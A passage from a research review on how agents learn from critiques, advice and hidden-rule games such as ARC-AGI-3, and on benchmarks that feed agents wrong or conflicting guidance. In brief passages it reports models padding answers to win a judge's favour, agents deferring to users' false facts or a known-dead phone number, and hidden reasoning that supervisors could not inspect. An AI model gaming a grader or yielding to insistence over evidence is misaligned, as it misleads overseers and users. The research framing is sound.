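(R(y₁) − b) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where R(y₁) is the reward for the corrected answer, b is the average reward for the first attempts, and π(y₁ | x₀) is the probability that the model would write y₁ from the problem alone. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises this probability fastest. If one in four first attempts was right, b is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75, and an incorrect one gets −0.25.

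Subtracting the average reward of the *corrected* answers would be more usual. But when all the corrections were right, which is when the critiques had worked best, every answer would get a weight of zero and the model would learn nothing.

Strictly, the formula should also account for the help the model had in writing y₁. The exact adjustment weights each answer by a ratio of two probabilities, which can become extremely large or small for long answers. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without this adjustment.

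Their other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards, much as Dynalang learns to predict language. It adds a loss of −log P(critique | problem, answer). The model can then write critiques of its own answers when no judge is available.

The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Corrected answers | Predicted critiques |
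|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were large on puzzles like those used in training and much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Simply rewarding both attempts taught the model to use critiques but did not help it solve logic puzzles without them. Its first-attempt accuracy was 35.2%, slightly lower than that of a model trained on single attempts.

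The model trained on corrected answers did worse when the judge marked answers only as correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the judge had 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model it was training, so part of the gain may come from the judge's greater knowledge. A judge the same size as that model might help much less.

### Helping only when the learner is stuck

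Many training methods have a model write a group of answers and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, as is common, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) found that 74% of groups in one set of programming exercises provided no learning signal.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed a method called GOLF for this problem in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. GOLF shows the model all its failed answers with their critiques and has it write new ones. If none of the answers in the original group succeeded, GOLF adds a successful revision to the group. The model can learn from this revision because it scores above the group's average.

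On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models answer everyday requests, GOLF needed 80 training steps to match the final score of ordinary training, which took 2.25 times as many. The ratio was similar on two other conversation tests and about 1.5 in programming. Each GOLF step may need more computation than an ordinary step, though, because it also generates revised answers.

Adding a revision only when the model was stuck produced scores about 27% higher than adding one to every group.

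### Useless critiques and mistaken judges

Because a critique can be correct without helping the learner, Singh and colleagues trained the critic as well. Their critic receives a reward only if the other model's next answer is right, so it learns to write critiques that model can use. On MATH-500, accuracy was 36.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6% with an untrained critic and 46.6% when the two models trained together. Singh and colleagues' model still reads a critique before giving its final answer, unlike the model trained by Song and colleagues.

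Mistaken rewards are more dangerous than useless critiques. In the example above, if a judge accepts a wrong correction, the answer gets a weight of +0.75 instead of −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the error, even without the judge or the critique.

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer against a known solution. Huang and colleagues also gave the mathematics critic the correct answer, so their mathematics results provide little evidence about unreliable criticism. In creative writing and conversation, the reward usually depends on a language model's judgment. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which such models wrote flawed critiques even when their overall verdicts were right.

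Language models that act as judges often prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its score by padding them. Padding cannot explain GOLF's gain on AlpacaEval, because its win rate rose from 53% to 70% when adjusted for length. But language models judged the answers both in training and in the final test, and they may share other preferences that people don't. Researchers could measure the harm from mistaken rewards by inserting errors into the judge's verdicts at a known rate.

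### A sensible rule that sent an agent in circles

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, used human advice to guide exploration in the video game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child. Their agent describes the game with simple facts, such as "on a ladder". Before each action, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1:

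- If u is below ε, it takes a random action.
- If u is between ε and ρ, and it has advice for the situation, it takes the advised action.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest learned value.

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the agent follows the advice half the time. Both numbers can shrink during training, so the agent comes to rely on what it has learned.

This rule affects only which actions the agent tries. But Golivand and colleagues also had the advice change the learned values. Whenever the agent takes the advised action, the method raises that action's value, Q, at least a small margin δ above the best alternative:

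new Q(advised) = max(Q(advised), highest other Q + δ)

In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the agent learned to play well unaided. Golivand and colleagues then gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and its learning got much worse. It began climbing down ladders so it could climb back up.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Reinforcement learning agents usually multiply the value of the next situation by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 (a different γ from the one that adjusted map features). Going down one step leaves the agent on the ladder, so going down is worth γ × V, where V is the value of being on a ladder. The method makes going up worth δ more than that. Since V is the value of the best action, V = γV + δ, which gives

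V = δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a margin of only 0.1, V rises to 10, although climbing earns no reward. If reaching the child is worth 5, an agent at the top of the ladder will prefer to go back down.

The outcome bonus that Biele and colleagues proposed for human advice-taking also inflates the value of a recommended option. In their card game, one draw did not affect the next, so only that option's value was inflated. In Kangaroo, the inflation spread to every action that led back to the ladder. The bias can therefore do more harm when actions have later consequences than it does in a bandit task.

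There is little numerical evidence of harm. Golivand and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour with three rules of good play written by GPT-5. The agent satisfied all three without advice, with the ladder rule alone, and with extra rewards for progress alone. It satisfied two when it had both the ladder rule and the rewards. The loop illustrates how advice can go wrong but isn't evidence of how often this happens.

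The agent did better when it could ask an expert about the situations where it was least sure what to do. In a version with an enemy monkey, it satisfied one of four rules without advice and three after asking up to three questions. It satisfied all four when the expert also said which facts justified the action. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the expert might say "move up" and explain that the reason is low oxygen. The agent can then use the advice whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen.

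### Paying for advice

Always asking for help can be worse than never asking. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, tested this with two simple navigation tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal. The agent could ask a small language model to suggest its next action. Their method decides when to ask, using the rule

ask if Δ − β ≥ c

Here Δ is the expected benefit of asking, β is a margin for error and c is the penalty for asking. To estimate Δ, the agent predicts which replies it might get and how well it would do after each. A reply that would not change the agent's action has no value, as in the earlier example of the forager and the expert.

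The table shows the average reward per episode and the total number of questions over 60 episodes, with an adviser of 7 billion parameters.

| When the agent asks | GoToObj reward | Questions | GoToLocal reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At every step, within a limit | 0.057 | 3,403 | 0.061 | 3,391 |
| When uncertain | 0.086 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the rule says to | 0.123 | 82 | 0.117 | 65 |

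The agent that asked at every step did worst because the adviser's mistakes kept overriding what it had learned. The rule helped a little on GoToObj, and a smaller adviser produced almost the same gain with 75 questions. On GoToLocal, neither adviser helped, but the agent still asked roughly 60 questions.

The main benefit came from asking rarely, while the agent still had a lot to learn. Choosing the right moments to ask does not seem to explain the gain, because an agent that asked the same number of questions early in training did about as well. The advantage faded with longer training and was no longer statistically significant after 500 episodes.

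Shihab and colleagues' agent also decided separately whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it. Before following a suggestion, the agent checked it against its own estimates of how good each action was. To test this check, the researchers corrupted some of the advice. Without the check, the agent followed every corrupted suggestion. The check reduced this to about 47%, but the agent then followed only 65% of the correct suggestions. When half the advice was corrupt, agents earned slightly more without the check, because it made them reject so much good advice. The check might still be worthwhile if a bad suggestion could cause serious harm.

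The researchers also tried an error margin of 2.14, which was large enough for their mathematical guarantee to hold. This was far more than any advice could be worth in these tasks, so the agent never asked for any.

### Learning how good an adviser is

An agent could also learn how much to trust its adviser. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) gave an agent beliefs about which of five types its adviser was. Each type suggests actions using the softmax rule, with its own strictness λ in place of β. An adviser with λ = 0 suggests actions at random, and one with λ = 10 nearly always suggests the best one.

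Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, and the agent knows this. It initially assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the adviser having λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. If the adviser suggests the worst action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability that the adviser is guessing (λ = 0) from 10% to 58%, and λ = 5 and λ = 10 become almost impossible. When the agent is unsure what the actions are worth, a surprising suggestion changes its beliefs about both the adviser and the situation.

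Advisers can get better or worse, so one version of the agent assumes a 5% chance at each step that the adviser has changed type. This version adapts faster when the adviser changes, but it also forgets what it has learned about a consistent adviser. Within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial, it again treats the five types as almost equally likely.

In Tag, the agent chases a moving target and can pause to ask for advice. Its score is negative, and closer to zero is better. Without advice, the agent averages −10.8.

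| What the agent assumes | Score, random adviser | Questions per trial | Score, excellent adviser | Questions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser is good (λ = 5) | −15.0 | 21.6 | −7.1 | 3.2 |
| Unknown type, fixed | −11.3 | 0.3 | −7.1 | 3.0 |
| Unknown type, may change | −12.6 | 5.8 | −7.2 | 2.8 |

The agent that learned about a fixed adviser soon stopped asking the random adviser questions. With the excellent adviser, it did about as well as the agent that had trusted that adviser from the start.

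In RockSample, an agent looks for valuable rocks and loses 1 point for each question it asks an adviser. The agents that could learn about their adviser never asked anything, and scored 10.2 even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that assumed the adviser was good asked 2.65 questions per trial and scored 11.8. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe not asking as rational, because under the agents' initial beliefs the expected benefit of a question did not make up for the lost point. But it is also an example of the hot stove effect, since an agent that never asks cannot discover that the answers are worth more than the points it would lose.

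None of the five types is worse than random, so the model cannot represent a consistent liar, and the agent could at best learn to ignore one. Adding a type with a negative λ, which favours bad actions, would let the agent learn to do the opposite of what it hears.

### Comparison with people

The agent that expects its adviser to change resembles one model of the people who saw false labels on buttons. In that model, trust in a label never fell to zero. Keeping some trust makes sense if advisers can improve, although it looks stubborn when the label never changes.

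Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent changes its trust according to how bad a suggestion is. People's trust is less selective. In the symbol task, participants still favoured the falsely praised symbol after dozens of disappointing outcomes. Children trusted a speaker less after one doubtful claim, but a clearly false claim reduced their trust no more than a doubtful one did.

However, it can do this only because it already knows the rules of the game and can calculate what each action is worth. A person in a new environment has to learn the rules and judge the adviser at the same time. A novice may mistake an excellent suggestion for a bad one, and so could lose trust in an adviser who knows much more than they do.

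People also seem more willing to test good advice. In the slot-machine games with changing hints, participants who had been told which arm was best still tried the others. The same habit would help an agent that had stopped asking questions or had never tested a false warning.

### Limits of small simulated tasks

These simulations provide little evidence about preventing serious harm. Golivand and colleagues removed coconuts, missiles and most other dangers from their games, and agents that failed could start again. The researchers measured whether advice speeds up learning on average. A method that does so could still be unacceptable for a learner with only one life if it occasionally caused a fatal mistake.

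The finding that constant advice was harmful also depends on the advisers Shihab and colleagues used, which were language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters that often suggested poor actions. A much better adviser might be worth consulting at every step, at least until the agent had learned the task. But the agent could become so dependent on the adviser that it did badly without it, as happened with the model that learned to use critiques.

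Most of the bad advice in these experiments was also random or accidental. Random errors tend to contradict one another and the agent's own experience, which makes them easier to detect. An outdated manual can be wrong in the same way every time, and a malicious adviser could build trust with good suggestions before giving a harmful one. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent would be especially vulnerable to such an adviser, because each good suggestion would increase its trust in the next.

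## Language model agents in environments whose rules they must discover

Most of the agents in these simulations could consult an adviser, though the advice was sometimes bad. Researchers have also tested how well language model agents learn an environment when nobody tells them its rules. Such an agent can usually keep what it learns during a game only as text or stored reasoning that it carries from one step to the next.

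### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out without instructions what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so it doesn't help to know, for example, that a key opens a door. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

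Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. So the claim that people can solve every game means only that some people can solve each one.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (typical person's actions / agent's actions)²

The typical person is roughly the median among those who completed the level. An agent that takes 100 actions where the typical person takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first, as efficiently as the typical person, scores 1/15, or about 7%.

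When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. An agent could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level, at a person's pace, in one game out of thirteen.

Two slightly later models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 replays of their games. The models often noticed what an action did without seeing what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should turn the bucket to copy a target picture. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following rules that did not apply.

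Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway, and the win strengthened the false belief, much as early luck strengthens people's trust in bad advice. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

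### Two harnesses and two kinds of memory

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score had reached 7.8% by July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one new model, each with a different harness. A harness is the software around a language model agent that gives it memory, tools and observations.

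In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
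| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly every game, but with the standard harness it probably lost conclusions it had reached and had to work them out again. This would explain why, on games that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter. Liu's note-writing agents also lost information between lives. But the adapter both preserves reasoning and condenses the conversation, so the scores don't show how much each change contributes to the gain.

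Astra also needed little experience. In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But this comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. The foundation paid participants for attending and for each game they finished, so they had no financial reason to save actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is also often quicker for a person than thinking, while Astra could reason at length before each move. Astra's 55 games at high effort cost about $340 each, while participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

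Later results are similar. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter. The team Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition with 72.56%. The winning systems in that competition are open source and can run offline.

### Rules written as notes and programs

Astra invented its own shorthand for the notes it kept in the standard harness. In one puzzle it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms that it identified by colour number. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing.

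ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes. It then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are world models that the agent can run, like the rule programs in Colas and colleagues' model, except that nobody gave Astra a language to write the rules in.

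Zeng and colleagues designed a harness, Schema, around this method. The agent writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen, and plans by running it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it. That gain is somewhat inflated, because they used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games on which the agent had scored below 80, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and a harness that suits some games can fail on others. The foundation found that one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

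### Finding the rules and using them

An agent that loses a game may have failed to discover the rules, or it may have known them and planned badly. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by telling the agent the rules.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) introduces 70 text games with hidden rules and hidden goals. The player usually sees a single line of characters and has to discover both by experimenting. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves, who normally lie, tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a "creative mode", in which players can experiment without losing steps or lives. Of the models tested on all 70 games, the strongest, Opus 5, won 50, and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one.

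Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short, accurate description of each game's rules and how to win, without any moves or strategies. With it, the model won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. In the one game it still lost, it passed seven of the eight levels instead of two. Discovering the rules was therefore by far the hardest part for this model.

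*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two models of very different strength. In its puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. In control runs, the model received general advice of the same length as the rules. The scores use a slightly modified ARC-AGI-3 formula and cover the first five levels of eight games.

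| Model | No added text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. The smaller model hardly improved, so it must have had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them. How much a true description helps a learner depends on whether the learner can plan with it. Both models took this test with extended reasoning switched off, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

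Ning and colleagues also tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each, without giving them the rules. GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the levels, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24%. A nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not mean that an agent can discover any set of rules. But the two results aren't directly comparable. In *WITNESS*, a run ends at the first level the agent fails, so an agent that gets stuck on the sixth level can't attempt the rest. The harness kept the agent's written hypotheses and a record of its recent attempts, which makes it more like ARC Prize's standard harness than like the adapter.

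A harness that allowed code also raised Opus 5's score on the first five levels of the private games from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of this gain came from programs that found the right path by submitting three or more in one turn. Without the levels solved this way, the score was 55.3. In the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench, by contrast, three models did no better with tools than without them. Code seems to help most when the agent can search through possible solutions, and less when it has to think of an unusual rule.

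Some of the early failures may also have come more from trouble perceiving the games than from trouble discovering their rules. Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark. The foundation argues that perception was not the problem, because models of that period could solve some of the original games with the right harness. Ning and colleagues found that whether perception is a problem depends on the model. When they replaced their text version of the board with a raw grid of colours, Opus 4.8's score halved but Opus 5's barely changed.

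### People and agents on the same games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They compared 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people with 119 successful runs by agents. The agents used Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in one of three harnesses, including Schema.

| | People | Agents |
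|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Playthroughs with a rough, incomplete description of a rule | 50% | 14% |
| Information-seeking actions with no hypothesis in mind | 41% | 11% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49% | 49% |

People and agents corrected their mistakes at about the same rate, but 15 human mistakes are too few for a precise comparison. Agents had forty times as many recorded mistakes, but this may be partly because they wrote out their theories in notes and code, where errors are easy to find, while people often said nothing or only "oh". The table also leaves out failed attempts, including any in which a false belief made the game impossible to win, so the true correction rates are probably lower for both groups.

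In about a quarter of the cases where a player drew a wrong conclusion, the player won without correcting it. Winning a game is therefore weak evidence that the player understood it, as the earlier example of Opus 4.7's imagined teleportation also shows.

People were more willing than agents to press something just to see what it did. They also got by with vaguer ideas, such as "the enemy follows me", where an agent might record exact coordinates. A vague rule is quicker to form and harder to contradict, which may be another reason people had fewer recorded errors. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify most of the statements and actions, though manual checks of samples found few mistakes.

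Liu and colleagues also examined Astra's public games, which are not in the table. With the standard harness, it finished 12 of the 25 games, and they found evidence in its records that it had recognised 78% of the rules it could have observed. With the adapter, it finished all 25, but they found such evidence for only 41%. It presumably understood more of the games with the adapter, but much of its thinking was in the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. A person supervising such an agent could see that it was succeeding without being able to check what it had inferred about the rules.

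### Choosing which evidence to collect

An agent can learn slowly because it draws poor conclusions from its evidence or because it gathers the wrong evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, while some are randomly unavailable, and then says which one is the 90% button. The presses carry no reward or penalty.

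Each red result from a button multiplies the odds that it is the special one by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). If button A shows red on the first press, its probability of being special rises from 25% to 37.5%. With these numbers, the best strategy is to always press the available button that currently looks most likely to be special. An ideal player using this strategy names the right button in 67.8% of games.

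Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The gap between this rate and 67.8% is the loss from choosing evidence badly, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Player | Lost through choice of evidence | Lost through conclusions |
|---|---|---|
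| 46 people | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 mini and GLM-4.5. Overall, they did about as well as people. People chose their evidence almost perfectly but sometimes misjudged it, while the models judged evidence well but too often pressed buttons that were unlikely to be special. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly worse than people at choosing evidence.

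More reasoning reduced the loss from drawing conclusions by 10.9 points, but the loss from choosing evidence by only 3.0. Too little reasoning while choosing evidence does not seem to explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning before each press than before its final answer.

These models date from 2025, and Guiomar and colleagues did not test Astra. Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that newer models choose evidence better, or that choosing evidence well matters less in games where one observation is usually enough to establish what an action does.

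Models that answer without reasoning can be far more rigid. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. The models could reply with only one token, so they could not reason in writing. At the least random setting, when both planets held gold 25% of the time, the models chose one planet at least 80 times in 90% to 97% of runs. They switched after only 3% to 9% of their losses. People in an earlier experiment chose each option about half the time on average.

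Wang and colleagues explain this pattern with the same kind of model used for the ice cream customer. The best fit had a low learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.22, and a choice strictness β close to 5, the highest value they allowed. A learner like this updates its value estimates slowly but acts on even small differences between them, so early luck can keep it on the same choice for a long time.

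Sticking with their first choice cut the models' rewards very little. When the planets were equally good, any pattern of choices would have earned about 25 rewards on average. When planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models earned 73 or 74 rewards at their better settings, close to the 75 they could expect from always choosing X. But they nearly always tried X first, and Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which Y was better. Such a version would show whether the models could abandon a bad first choice, as would one in which a planet stopped giving rewards halfway through.

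### Noise, danger and the cost of exploring

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If touching a purple square is harmless once, it will always be harmless in that situation. Learning is much slower when outcomes depend on chance. In the button game, even the ideal player is right only 42% of the time after two presses and 83% after fifteen. Rare hazards take even longer to learn about. An agent that treats one good outcome as proof of a rule would learn quickly in ARC-AGI-3 but could be badly overconfident in a pharmacy or a power station.

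The scoring formula also does not distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. This is reasonable if all actions are equally risky, but an agent can choose riskier or safer ones. Suppose a typical person needs 60 actions to finish a level. A reckless agent that loses a life, starts again and finishes in 60 actions total scores 100%. A careful agent that never loses a life but takes 75 actions scores (60/75)², or 64%. That ranking makes sense in a game where losing a life only wastes moves, but it should be reversed for an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its records.

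The same is true of the programs that submitted several paths to see which one the game accepted. Wrong guesses do little harm in a puzzle, but an agent that tried several medicines on a patient to see which one worked could harm the patient.

An agent can still explore freely if it has somewhere safe to do so. In DiG-bench, creative mode provides this, and a software company can do the same by letting an agent practise on a copy of its systems. The copy has to be similar enough to the real systems that what the agent learns also applies to them, and the agent has to know which of the two it is using.

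Benchmarks could test caution more directly. Liu and colleagues recommend environments with hidden conditions, random outcomes and delayed effects, which would force agents to gather evidence over many actions. To measure safety as well, a designer could make some losses permanent and report them separately from the number of actions, so that an agent could not offset them by finishing in fewer actions.

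Correct guidance greatly reduces the need to explore. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rules of the DiG-bench games, it almost stopped using creative mode. In a dangerous environment, exploring less would prevent many mistakes if the rules were correct. But an agent that stops experimenting once it is told the rules may also take longer to notice a false one. Other researchers have tested this by deliberately giving agents wrong guidance.

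## Tests and incidents in which AI agents receive wrong, outdated or incomplete guidance

An AI agent doing office work may receive guidance from its user's request, a written procedure, descriptions of its software tools, reports from other agents and notes on its own earlier attempts. Any of these can be wrong. Researchers have tested agents by planting errors in this material, usually leaving the agent some way to discover them.

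### Small errors and false tool descriptions

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, and 25 that involved using several software applications. A language model wrote 12 altered versions of each task. Each version removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. The change was made to the user's request, the procedure, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. The agent could still complete the task, though sometimes only by asking the user a question.

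The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. A model's usual score was a poor predictor of how far its score would fall. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell only from 84.0 to 80.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Many of the planted errors were mild, such as a misspelt name, because the rules for writing them forbade changes to numbers, dates or the correct answer. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how agents handle a plausible falsehood.

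In tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5, with 19 tests of each kind. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of change affected different tasks. Still, a missing tool is much easier to notice than a false description. One description claimed that a file-reading tool worked only with certain types of file. An agent that believes this may never try the tool on other types, and so never find out that the claim is false (the hot stove effect).

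### False facts and outdated records

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks in which two sources of information disagreed. A language model played the user. In 71 tasks the user stated a false fact, in 93 the user's name did not match the customer account for their email address, and in 74 the agent found both a current and an outdated record. To pass, the agent had to recognise the conflict without revealing or changing protected information. The table shows the share of tasks that each of six models passed.

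| Model | False fact | Mismatched identity | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

Skill with one kind of conflict did not carry over to the others. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the nine models at handling outdated records and the worst at correcting false facts.

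In one task, a user who believed that sushi came from Korea asked for the import tariff based on its country of origin. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea, although they were instructed to correct false facts first. The example is somewhat artificial, because tariffs depend on where goods were made, not where a dish was invented. But the agents did no better on simpler facts, and the best model passed only seven of 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures. Agents tended to reason correctly only once the user sounded less sure, which suggests that they had the correct information but deferred to the user's confidence.

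Some agents gave in to the user even after identifying the error. In one of the personal-assistant tasks, a database listed a working phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 and other models used the old number after the user kept insisting on it. A user has the authority to decide whom to call, but insisting on a number is not evidence that it works. If the user had explained that the contact had just reactivated the old number, the agent would have had a reason to use it.

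### Colleagues who contradict each other

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one may act on another's mistaken report. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks of this kind. In one example, an agent relying on old stored data reports that a new software version is working and urges a second agent to send customers to it, but live monitoring shows that the version is failing. The second agent should check the monitoring screen and undo the change. Some tasks also require closing steps, such as releasing a shared file so that others can use it.

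Lai and colleagues told the agents that the reports conflicted but not which one was right. In 346 tasks, the fact that settled the conflict appeared only in an image. Stronger models usually inspected the images, while weaker ones tended to follow the misleading report.

GPT-6 Astra did best, but completed only 28.7% of the tasks. It passed 66.8% of the checks, but each task had five or six on average, and failing one meant failing the task. An agent could therefore work out which colleague was right and still fail because it forgot to release a file. Every model failed at least 58% of the closing steps, so the low completion rates do not mean that agents usually believed the wrong report.

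Lai and colleagues separated finding the truth from acting on it by comparing tasks in which agents only had to investigate a conflict with tasks in which they also had to resolve it. Agents completed 28.1% of the investigation-only tasks and 11.0% of those that also required a fix. In control scenarios where neither group of tasks required a fix, the two rates were nearly equal. Having to fix the problem lowered the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points, though with only 20 scenarios the evidence is borderline (p = 0.052). The tests were easier than real work in one respect, because agents were told about the conflict and didn't have to notice it themselves.

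### Lessons an agent wrote for itself

Many agents write down general lessons after finishing a task and reread them before later tasks. An agent can relearn a mistaken lesson after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should always search the cupboards first, and does so in its next ten tasks. If someone deletes the lesson but the agent then draws new lessons from the records of those tasks, it may write the same rule again.

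Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several kinds of memory using three models on household, shopping and science tasks, for nine combinations of model and task type. Each agent attempted 500 practice tasks over ten rounds and saved something from them to memory. It then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
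|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Its lessons | 49% |
| Its lessons and records of past attempts | 49% |
| Records of past attempts | 54% |
| Records, from which it could write temporary lessons | 60% |

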